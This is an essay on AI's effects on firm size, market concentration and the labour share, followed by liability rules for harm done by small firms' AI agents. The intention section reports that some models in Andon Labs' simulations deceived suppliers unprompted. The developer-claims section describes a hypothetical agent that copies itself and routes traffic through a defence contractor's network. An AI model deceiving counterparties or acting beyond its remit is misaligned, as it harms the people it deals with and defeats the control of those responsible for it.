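Medvi is one company, and people know about it because it is extraordinary. If AI were making firms smaller in general, one would expect some change in statistics on ordinary businesses after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Several of the relevant numbers were already changing long before that.

The Census Bureau's Nonemployer Statistics counted 15.4 million US businesses without paid employees in 1997 and 29.8 million in 2022. It includes businesses that have at least $1,000 in yearly receipts ($1 in construction) and are subject to federal income tax. Most are self-employed people, such as drivers, hairdressers and consultants, and their sales are usually small. Businesses without employees were already common in 1997, and their number nearly doubled before generative AI could have had much to do with it.

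The Bureau's Business Formation Statistics count applications for the tax number that a business needs to hire staff, though many businesses without staff also apply for one. Applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, during the pandemic. Many applicants never start trading, so the series measures interest in starting a business better than it measures the number of new firms.

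New firms that hire people were also getting smaller before language models could have been the cause. Reedy and Litan, in *Starting Smaller; Staying Smaller* (2011), found that new employers opened with about 7.5 jobs on average in the 1990s but about 4.9 by the end of the 2000s.

The rise in solo founders fits the timing of AI somewhat better. Carta, which makes software for managing company shares, reported in its *Solo Founders Report 2025* that the share of new US start-ups on its platform with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Founders who can get code and advice from AI may feel less need for a co-founder. But Carta's customers are mostly companies that hope to raise money from investors, and a solo founder can have a hundred employees, so the share who start alone is weak evidence about headcount.

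Sales per employee are very high at some AI start-ups. Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds websites and apps from a written description, announced in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with 45 employees. That is $2.2 million per employee, more than twice the figure for Hims & Hers. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income scaled up to a year, so a company can reach $100 million before it has taken in that much. Lovable also rents the AI models it depends on, and the people who build those models work for other companies, as Medvi's doctors do.

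Start-ups appear in such comparisons because they grew quickly. A two-person company that used the same tools but sold only $40,000 of software would get little attention. The dating site Plenty of Fish also had very high revenue per employee before AI agents existed. Measuring what AI does to a typical firm requires comparing firms that adopted it with similar firms that didn't.

### Whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer people

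*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. It uses online CVs and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because adopters hired fewer people rather than dismissed more. Senior employment did not fall in the same way. An adopter's total headcount could therefore change little even as it stopped hiring graduates.

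Adopters may have differed from other firms in ways that had nothing to do with AI. For example, many technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, and they were also quick to adopt AI. The definition also misses companies that use AI without advertising for a specialist, so Medvi would probably count as a non-adopter.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many US employers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. This estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, so over-hiring is a less likely explanation. But it compares occupations, so it can't show whether the firms that cut young workers were the ones using AI.

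Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and many used them, but their average earnings and hours did not change by more than about 1%. Denmark may differ from the United States, and a study of people who have jobs can miss those whom firms never hired.

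The 2026 surveys by Bonney and colleagues and by Yotzov and colleagues also found that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. The executives in the Yotzov survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, or seven people in a company of a thousand.

These studies suggest that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations but has not yet made firms much smaller. They mostly cover chatbots and coding assistants from 2023 to 2025. AI agents that can finish a day's work alone are newer, so the effect may already be larger than the studies measured.

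Company announcements are poor evidence that AI has replaced workers. *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, by the technology consultancy Forrester, argues that when technology companies cut jobs to pay for AI infrastructure, people wrongly report that AI has replaced the workers. If it had, AI would be doing their work the day after they left, which Forrester thinks is rare. Payroll data have a similar weakness, because a firm that moves its customer service to an outside call centre shrinks just as much as one that gives the work to AI agents. Researchers would need to track what firms buy from other companies as well as whom they employ.

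## Superstar firms and the concentration of markets

Economists use the term "superstar firm" for a highly productive company that makes a large share of its industry's sales with relatively little labour. They were studying such firms before AI agents existed, and much of their work is about the labour share, the part of a firm's or an economy's income that goes to workers. If sales move to firms that need few workers, the labour share of the whole economy falls, even if no firm replaces workers with software.

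### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of an industry's sales, jobs or assets that its largest firms hold. The simplest measure is the combined share of the top 4 or top 20 firms, but it doesn't reflect how that share is divided among them.

The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of sales and adding up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and an industry of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. Suppose four firms each have 20% of sales and twenty others have 1% each. The top four hold 80%, and the index is 4 × 400 + 20 × 1 = 1,620. If one of the four grows to 65% and the other three shrink to 5% each, the top four still hold 80%, but the index rises to 4,320. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous threshold was 2,500.

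Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts sales or jobs. If a firm triples its sales without hiring anyone, sales in its industry become more concentrated but employment does not.

### Superstar firms and the labour share

The main study, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), uses data from the US Economic Census, which takes place every five years. It covers 676 industries from 1982 to 2012 (from 1992 in finance, utilities and transport), in six sectors that account for about 80% of US employment and GDP.

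In the study's simplest model, a firm's labour share is α/*m*, where α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour, and *m* is the markup, or the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.7, a firm that sells at cost pays 70% of its income to labour, while a firm that charges 1.75 times its cost pays 40%. More productive firms tend to have lower costs, larger sales and higher markups, so they tend to have lower labour shares.

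Suppose firm A pays 40% of its income to labour and firm B pays 70%. If A has 30% of the market, the overall labour share is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70 = 61%. If A's share of the market rises to 60%, the overall labour share falls to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52%, even though neither firm has changed how it divides its own income.

Autor and colleagues explain such a shift by tougher competition. When buyers become more sensitive to price, perhaps because they can compare prices online, the weakest firms lose customers to the strongest. Each surviving firm also has to cut its markup, which raises its own labour share. These two effects move the overall labour share in opposite directions, so the theory alone doesn't settle whether it falls. In the full model, it falls only if a few firms are far more productive than the rest.

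To find out which effect was larger, the study split the change in the labour share into parts. For firms that survive from one census to the next, it writes the overall labour share as

*S* = *S̄* + Σ(*ω*ᵢ − *ω̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*),

where *S*ᵢ is a firm's labour share, *ω*ᵢ is its share of the market, and a bar marks a simple average across firms. In the example, *S̄* is 55% throughout. The second term falls from +6 points to −3, so it accounts for the entire 9-point drop. Two further terms cover firms that close and firms that open.

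In manufacturing, payroll as a share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials and similar inputs) fell by 16.1 percentage points over the thirty years. At the average surviving firm, this share fell by only 2.9 points. The movement of business between surviving firms lowered the overall share by 13.2 points, closures lowered it by 5.1, and new firms raised it by 5.2. When Autor and colleagues included benefits such as health insurance, labour's share at the average surviving firm barely fell.

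For the other sectors they had to use payroll as a share of sales, a cruder measure. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Movement between survivors | Closures and new firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
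| Utilities and transport (from 1992) | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance (from 1992) | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Shifts in activity between firms lowered the labour share in every sector, as the theory predicts. But the overall labour share hardly fell in most sectors outside manufacturing, and it rose in finance. Autor and colleagues advise caution about the finance figures, and the national accounts show a clearer decline elsewhere.

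The split can also misclassify the effects of AI. The first column is a simple average, so it gives the largest firm the same weight as the smallest. Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms, and the largest, with 60% of the market, replaces staff with AI agents and cuts its own labour share by 10 percentage points. The industry's labour share falls by 6 points, but the simple average falls by only 0.01 points. The formula therefore attributes almost all of the drop to movement between firms, even though no sales have moved. A researcher who used this method on data from the 2020s could mistake automation at a few very large companies for a shift of sales towards them.

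Autor and colleagues found that industries whose sales became more concentrated had larger falls in the labour share. In manufacturing, a 10-point rise in the top four firms' share of sales went with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. The link was negative in all six sectors, and almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as in others. It disappeared when they measured the concentration of jobs instead of sales, as one would expect if leading firms gain sales without hiring in proportion.

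The leading firms also became more specialised. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average, and by 2012 in fewer than nine. Amazon, which keeps entering new industries, is an exception. The last great fall in the cost of handling information, from computers and the internet, therefore coincided with leading firms operating in fewer industries. This doesn't refute the theory that AI agents will produce conglomerates, since that theory concerns costs that have yet to fall.

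### Efficiency or market power

A firm can grow because it is better or because it faces less competition, and sales become concentrated in either case. Autor and colleagues favour the first explanation for most industries. Productivity grew faster in industries where sales were becoming more concentrated, and European countries showed similar trends even though their competition authorities had been stricter.

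The best-known evidence for the second is *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), which used the accounts of listed US companies to estimate that the average markup rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61%. The median markup did not change. The increase came mainly from the firms with the highest markups, which also gained a larger share of sales.

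Nobody can see a company's marginal cost in its accounts, so they estimated the markup as

*μ* = *θ* × sales / cost of goods sold,

where *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when the firm spends 1% more on those direct costs. If *θ* is 0.85, a company with sales of $100 million and direct costs of $70 million has an estimated markup of 21%.

In a comment published under the same title, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the original code had dropped 27% of the available observations, with no mention of this in the article. Most of these came from companies that don't report overheads separately, including Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS. When they restored those companies and excluded finance, the average markup rose only from just below 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016. Finance distorts the results because the data include a lender's interest income in sales but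 usually exclude its interest payments from direct costs. This method gives an estimated markup of 2,130% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2016.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied that outliers among drug companies had produced these findings. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and found much the same pattern. On the evidence so far, their argument is stronger, and the tripling of markups is not a reliable figure for the whole economy.

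Both sides agree that sales have moved towards high-markup firms. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, still conclude that markups rose, but attribute this largely to shifts in market share. The main dispute is over whether firms raised their own markups. The original article found that the average firm had, which suggests weaker competition. In the full sample without finance, the average firm had lowered its markup. Falling markups within firms, together with a shift of sales to high-markup firms, are what Autor and colleagues' model predicts when competition gets tougher. Benkard and colleagues point out that a move towards more capital-intensive technology, or into new and less competitive markets, could produce a similar pattern.

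Studies of single industries, which can use much better data on prices and costs, mostly point to technology too. Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power* reviews several that span decades and concludes that technological advances were the main cause of change, including in some industries where market power may have grown. But a firm that first wins by being more efficient can later use its profits to keep competitors out.

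AI agents could make markups even harder to measure. If the company with $100 million in sales and $70 million in direct costs also has $20 million in overheads, it makes $10 million in profit. It might then replace customer service staff, whose $17 million cost it counted as direct, with AI agents that cost the same but count as overheads because they are a software subscription. Its prices and profit would stay the same, but its estimated markup would rise from 21% to 60%. If the whole industry did this, a new estimate of *θ* should correct part of the error.

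### A longer period and smaller markets

US business assets have become more concentrated over about the past century. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) draws on newly digitised US tax statistics from 1918 to 2018. Between the early 1930s and 2018, the top 1% of corporations increased their share of corporate assets from 70% to 97%, and the top 0.1% increased theirs from 47% to 88%. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

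A trend this long is hard to explain by changes that began in the 1980s, such as laxer competition policy or the personal computer, though these may have sped it up in some industries. Profit as a share of sales showed no long-run trend over the century, which also counts against the idea that market power grew steadily, but Kwon and colleagues note that their data don't measure competition.

National concentration figures can also mislead, because people buy haircuts and groceries near home. Suppose a town has two hardware shops with equal sales, so its Herfindahl index is 5,000. A national chain opens a branch, and each of the three shops ends up with a third of sales. The town's index falls to 3,333, while the chain's national share rises. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2018), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, found this pattern in many US industries between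 1990 and 2014. When a leading firm opened a new site, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years. In a brief on the same research, the Cato Institute reports that industries with falling local concentration account for 77% of employment and 70% of sales.

Using census data, Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen found in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* that local sales concentration rose between 1992 and 2017, while local job concentration fell by 5%. Jobs became less concentrated because people moved from manufacturing, where a few employers dominate a county, into services, where many employers compete. If each industry had kept its 1992 share of jobs, local job concentration would have risen by about 9%. Someone looking for any job in the county may therefore have more employers to choose from, while a machinist who can't easily change trades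 has fewer.

Measured concentration depends as much on how products are defined as on how places are. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), studied much narrower markets than the census does. They found 42.2% of these markets highly concentrated, more than earlier work had suggested, but concentration in them had been falling since 1994, while across broader sectors it had been rising. They attribute this to efficient firms entering one another's markets, so that each market has more sellers while the same large firms appear in more of them.

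Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023) extended the 2020 study's national series on sales, which ended in 2012, to 2017. All of these series stop before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they can show how earlier technology affected markets but not how AI agents are affecting them.

### Which firms gain from AI

The best historical evidence on AI is *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024), which used CVs and job advertisements to see which US companies hired people with AI skills between 2010 and 2018. Companies that increased their AI staff by one standard deviation more than others had sales growth about 20 percentage points higher over the eight years. The growth came mainly from new products and went mostly to companies that were already large. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

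However, those companies' employment grew almost as fast as their sales. The AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions from a company's own data, and using it took specialists and a lot of data. A business can now rent an AI agent by the month, which removes much of the advantage large firms had. The study is therefore good evidence that technology favours large firms when it is scarce and difficult to use, but weaker evidence that AI agents will do the same.

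Being able to rent AI doesn't make small and large firms equal competitors. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, 2025) found that manufacturers' productivity tended to fall when they first adopted AI, especially at older plants, before rising. A large company can survive a few bad years more easily than a small one can. In the 2026 Census figures, large US firms also still used AI much more than small ones did. The smallest firms used it slightly more than those with five to nine employees, which may be an early sign that AI helps both the smallest and the largest firms.

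AI agents might affect market shares more as buyers than as workers. Suppose fifty laboratories grind identical lenses at different prices, and each buyer asks three of them at random and picks the cheapest. The cheapest laboratory is among the three 6% of the time, so it gets 6% of the orders. If every buyer has an AI agent that asks all fifty, the cheapest laboratory gets every order it can fill. Competition is fiercer, prices fall, and sales become far more concentrated. This is the superstar mechanism, and Autor and colleagues mention easier price comparison as a possible cause of it. Differences in quality, delivery times and limited capacity would soften the effect, but probably wouldn't reverse it.

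AI agents that set prices may weaken competition even in markets that are not concentrated. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible "backdoor collusion", in which a supplier sells competing firms AI agents that are good at keeping prices high together. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, that algorithms can keep prices high outside the laboratory as well. If a thousand small shops rented the same pricing agent, the Herfindahl index of their sales could be as low as 10 and customers might still pay close to a monopoly price.

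### Many small firms and a few suppliers of models

That could happen in a two-layer market, where many small firms sell to the public but all depend on a few companies for their AI models. Medvi and Lovable already rent much of what they need from others, and the one-person company that Altman forecast would too.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) explains why the number of AI model suppliers may stay small. Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs $1, a supplier that sells 100 million units must charge $11 per unit to break even, while one that sells a billion must charge only $2. A general model can also serve lawyers, programmers and shopkeepers, which spreads the training cost over many industries. Computing power, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. *AI and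 the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) makes a similar argument about development costs and adds that use and feedback can improve a model, but it gives no data on the size of that advantage.

Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading suppliers of AI models rather than a monopoly, but warned that it might not last. They were particularly concerned that the market could tip, meaning that a small lead could grow until nobody else could catch up, and that suppliers could move into their customers' businesses. Anthropic, for example, sells models to companies that make programming tools and also sells a programming tool of its own.

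Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated how businesses divided their spending on language models in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025):

| Supplier | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Everyone else | 31% | 12% |

The three largest suppliers had 88% of this spending in 2025. Their shares alone give a Herfindahl index of 2,770, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index was already high in 2023, when the same three contributed 2,693, but a different company led then, and it lost nearly half its share over the next two years. One would expect this pattern if fixed costs limit the number of suppliers but customers can switch between them easily. The figures come from Menlo, which is an investor in Anthropic, and they leave out consumers. They are also a year old, and this market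 changes quickly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what suppliers can charge. Suppose a leading model saves a business $10 on each task. If the business had no alternative, the supplier could charge up to $10. But if an open-weight model saves $8 and costs $1 to run, the business can use it and keep $7, so the supplier of the leading model can charge at most $3. Open-weight models have this effect even if hardly anyone uses them, so their market share is a poor guide to their importance. Menlo put that share at only 11% in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier.

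This protection depends on the gap in quality and on someone continuing to pay for the training. If the open-weight model saved only $3 and still cost $1, the limit would rise from $3 to $8. A company that gives its model away needs another way to recover the cost, and it can stop releasing new versions at any time. The business also needs computers to run the model, so part of the profit may move to the companies that own them.

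### More firms and more concentrated profits

An invented industry shows how concentration can differ between the firms that use AI models and the firms that supply them. At first, 1,000 equal firms each have sales of $1 million and make $100,000 in profit. AI agents then let one person run such a business, and 10,000 one-person firms replace the original firms, each with sales of $100,000. Each new firm pays $40,000 a year for AI models and $55,000 for everything else, including the founder's salary, which leaves $5,000 in profit. Four suppliers provide all the models, which costs them a total of $250 million.

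| | Before AI agents | With AI agents | With model prices 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the industry | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Herfindahl index of the industry's sales | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Profit of those firms | $100 million | $50 million | $170 million |
| Profit of the four model suppliers | 0 | $150 million | $30 million |
| Model suppliers' share of all profit | 0 | 75% | 15% |

The industry now has ten times as many firms and its sales are less concentrated than ever, but four companies outside it collect three quarters of the profit. A competition authority that looked only at the industry's sales would miss this concentration of profit.

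In the last column, a 30% cut in the price of the models reduces the suppliers' share of profit from 75% to 15%, because most of their revenue goes on costs. But competition may force the small firms to pass all of the savings on to their customers. The small firms' profit would then stay at $50 million, and the suppliers' share would be 37.5%. Customers would gain the most, but no measure of concentration would show this.

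Official statistics could overstate concentration in such an economy whether they leave out the smallest firms or include them. The Economic Census leaves out businesses without employees. If an industry's top four firms sell $400 million, other employers sell $600 million and founders working alone with AI agents sell $250 million, the census would put the top four's share at 40% when it is 32%. Tax data include founders who form corporations, but counting them can raise the top 1%'s share of assets even when no large company has grown. Among 100,000 corporations, the top 1% is the largest 1,000. If another 100,000 tiny ones register, it becomes the largest 2,000, and its share goes up. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1% as a share of the top 10%, which is less sensitive to an influx of very small firms.

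## Who pays when an AI-run firm causes harm

When many small firms rent AI agents from a few large suppliers, the firm that deals with the customer may have far less money than its supplier. This affects who, if anyone, pays for an injury.

Suppose two founders sell a herbal sleep supplement online, and an AI agent answers their customers' questions. A customer who takes blood thinners asks whether the supplement is safe, and the agent says it is, but the combination can cause bleeding. The customer is hospitalized and loses $400,000 in medical bills and earnings. Neither founder saw the exchange. The customer could bring several kinds of claim, which differ mainly in whose mistake they have to prove.

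### An employer's liability with no employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work. If a human clerk had given the same answer, the customer would only need to show that the clerk was careless while doing the job. The company would have to pay even if the founders had hired a well-qualified clerk and trained them properly.

Vicarious liability fits an AI agent badly because it makes the company pay for someone else's wrong, and here no employee has done anything wrong. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be an employee or owe anyone a duty of care. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) add that a legal agency relationship needs both sides' agreement, which an AI agent can't give. Gabison and Xian still think vicarious liability may suit AI agents better as they become more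 autonomous, because their work will look more like a service than a product.

If courts accept that, a company might argue that its AI agent is more like an independent contractor, whose wrongs it usually wouldn't have to pay for. Courts settle such arguments partly by asking how much control the company had. Founders who write an AI agent's instructions have a lot of control, so this defence would probably fail in the supplement case. But unless courts or lawmakers extend the rule to AI agents, replacing the clerk with software makes the customer's claim harder to win, because the customer has to show that the company itself was at fault.

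### Carelessness in choosing or supervising the AI agent

In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of a 2025 bill on AI. A company can fail to take ordinary care by choosing an unsuitable AI agent or by not supervising it. Gabison and Xian suggest that if the agent then delegates parts of the job to other AI agents, a mistake in choosing them is more likely to count as poor supervision by the company.

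The founders would have a weak defence if they had never tested the AI agent on questions about medicines or had ignored earlier complaints. Their defence would be stronger if they had tested it thoroughly and regularly checked a sample of its answers. If experts testified that a careful company checks 5% of answers, and the founders had done so, they would probably win, even though the check had only a one-in-twenty chance of catching this answer. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Some people would then be injured without anyone being at fault, and they would bear the cost themselves.

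The founders could also say that nobody could have foreseen this particular answer. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that AI developers shouldn't escape liability merely because the harm came about in a new, complex or obscure way. The same reasoning seems right for the founders because, even without foreseeing the exact answer, they could easily have predicted that people would ask a supplement seller about their medicines and that some answers would be wrong.

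California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban narrow. The founders can still dispute that the answer caused the bleeding or that they could have foreseen it. They can also show that other people were partly to blame, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. AB 316 doesn't make a company automatically liable when its AI agent does harm, so the customer still has to prove negligence or find another basis for the claim.

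### What the AI agent told the customer

Contract law is easier to apply to AI agents because it has long dealt with automatic ordering systems. Connecticut's statute, for example, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing, so a company can't escape a sale by saying that nobody approved it.

The AI agent's answer may also have become part of the contract. In most US states, a seller's factual statement about goods can count as a warranty if it helped persuade the buyer. If the customer bought the supplement after the agent said it was safe with blood thinners, the company may have broken that warranty. This may be the customer's best claim, because it doesn't depend on whether the company was careless in choosing its software. The claim is weaker if the customer bought the bottle before asking, and it may not help a friend who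 took a capsule from it.

The best-known case about a chatbot's statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot while booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and it wrongly said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the site gave the correct rule. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt filed a claim with the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

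Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the airline's website.

The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue statement, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages.

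*Moffatt* shows how little patience a tribunal may have for the idea that a chatbot is separate from the company using it. People often cite the case as proof that companies answer for their AI, but the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, also calls the tribunal's analysis rather superficial. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so a company that could prove it had taken such care might have won. With $400,000 at stake, the supplement company would certainly try to prove that it had.

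A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's defence that users can check the information themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The supplement company couldn't easily rely on that defence in Germany either. However, the ruling concerned what an AI system wrote, not an AI agent's actions, such as placing an order or breaking into a computer.

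No court seems to have issued a leading judgment yet on harm from an AI agent's own actions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warned that existing US law might not cover rogue AI agents. Congress was drafting bills. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability.

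### Claims against the developer

The customer might prefer to sue the AI model's developer, which probably has much more money. Under US product liability law, a product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault, or a missing warning. Liability for some defects is strict, meaning the maker has to pay however careful it was. For a design defect, courts often ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

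Whether an AI model is a product is less clear. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that US courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, but some have begun to analyse AI systems as products with a design. The developer would also point out that the founders chose to use a general model for health questions and wrote its instructions. Its case would be stronger if its terms forbade medical advice.

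It can also be hard to find out whose AI agent made the mistake. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies, and one of them routes the traffic through a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the route. The supplement customer knows whose website gave the answer, but might not know which developer to sue if the AI agent there had consulted three others.

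European law will soon be clearer because the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If a component is defective, its maker is liable along with the maker of the whole product. If the founders built their AI agent on a developer's model, the company may count as the maker of the AI agent and the developer as the maker of a component. The customer could then claim the full amount from either. If the maker is outside the EU,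 the customer can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative, and in some cases against the business that stores and ships the product.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once the customer shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, which could include the AI agent's logs. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can make a similar presumption if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could matter a lot for a two-person company, where there may be no other witnesses.

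The directive might still not cover the supplement case, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court applied the old directive to a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The developer could argue that its AI model also only gave wrong advice, and the customer could reply that software that invents medical facts is unsafe. The customer seems to have the better argument, since the software produced the advice and didn't merely carry it, but no court has settled this under the new rules.

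The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't cover Moffatt's lost fare. It excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may appeal to AI developers who don't fully understand their own models.

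Headcount matters in one provision, which lets a company that builds another firm's software into its product agree not to recover its losses from that firm, but only if the firm is small. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and also limits its turnover or assets, so a two-person company with Medvi's sales wouldn't qualify. The agreement affects only how the two businesses divide the cost, and neither can limit by contract what it owes the injured customer.

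### AI agents and intention

Some legal claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. If a human clerk had known the supplement was dangerous and told the customer it was safe, the customer could sue for fraud and perhaps win punitive damages. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape such claims by using AI agents, which don't have intentions in the way people do.

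Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which judge conduct by what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what anyone was thinking. Where necessary, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law normally requires proof that a person acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had behaved reasonably. Existing stricter standards, such as the high level of care a trustee owes, would stay the same. Their general principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI agent shouldn't reduce the care people owe.

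They argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect their freedom. For example, US law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases because people who feared being sued over an honest mistake might stay silent. An AI program has no such freedom to protect, and fear doesn't stop it from speaking.

This proposal would help the supplement customer, but it does not fully settle whose conduct the court should measure. If the court compares the AI agent's answer with what a reasonable clerk would have said, the company loses, because a reasonable clerk would have told the customer to ask a doctor. If the court asks whether the founders took reasonable care in setting up the AI agent, they may win. Ayres and Balkin's principle about replacing human agents points to the first test. But in their own example of an AI model that falsely accuses someone of crimes, they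 reject the comparison with a careless journalist and ask whether the developer designed the model negligently.

Gervais and Nay reject the premise that something without a mind cannot have intentions. In their view, the law uses intention to decide who is responsible, and has never used it to describe what went on in someone's head. In a well-known American case, a man who signed a contract to sell his farm later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the contract because he had acted as if he were serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or company behind the agent.

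The two positions overlap, because Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intentions to AI. They differ most when an AI agent deceives someone without being told to, as some models did to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations. Under an objective standard, a company that had taken reasonable precautions might owe nothing. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court could treat the deception as fraud by the company. That would give companies a strong reason to look for deceptive behaviour before customers find it, but it could also punish founders for a lie that no person told or wanted. It seems fairer to make the company compensate the victim and to punish only people who knew about the deception or ignored signs of it.

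### When the company cannot pay

A victim who wins in court may still not be paid. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Limited liability means that its owners can lose what they invested but normally don't owe its debts. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this lack of assets leaves some victims uncompensated and makes accidents more likely.

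An AI agent that gives one customer a dangerous answer will probably give it to others. If 125 customers each lose $400,000, the harm totals $50 million. Suppose the supplement company has $1 million in assets and a 2% chance each year of causing that much harm. It could cut the chance to 0.5% by spending $300,000 a year on tests and on pharmacists who review the agent's answers.

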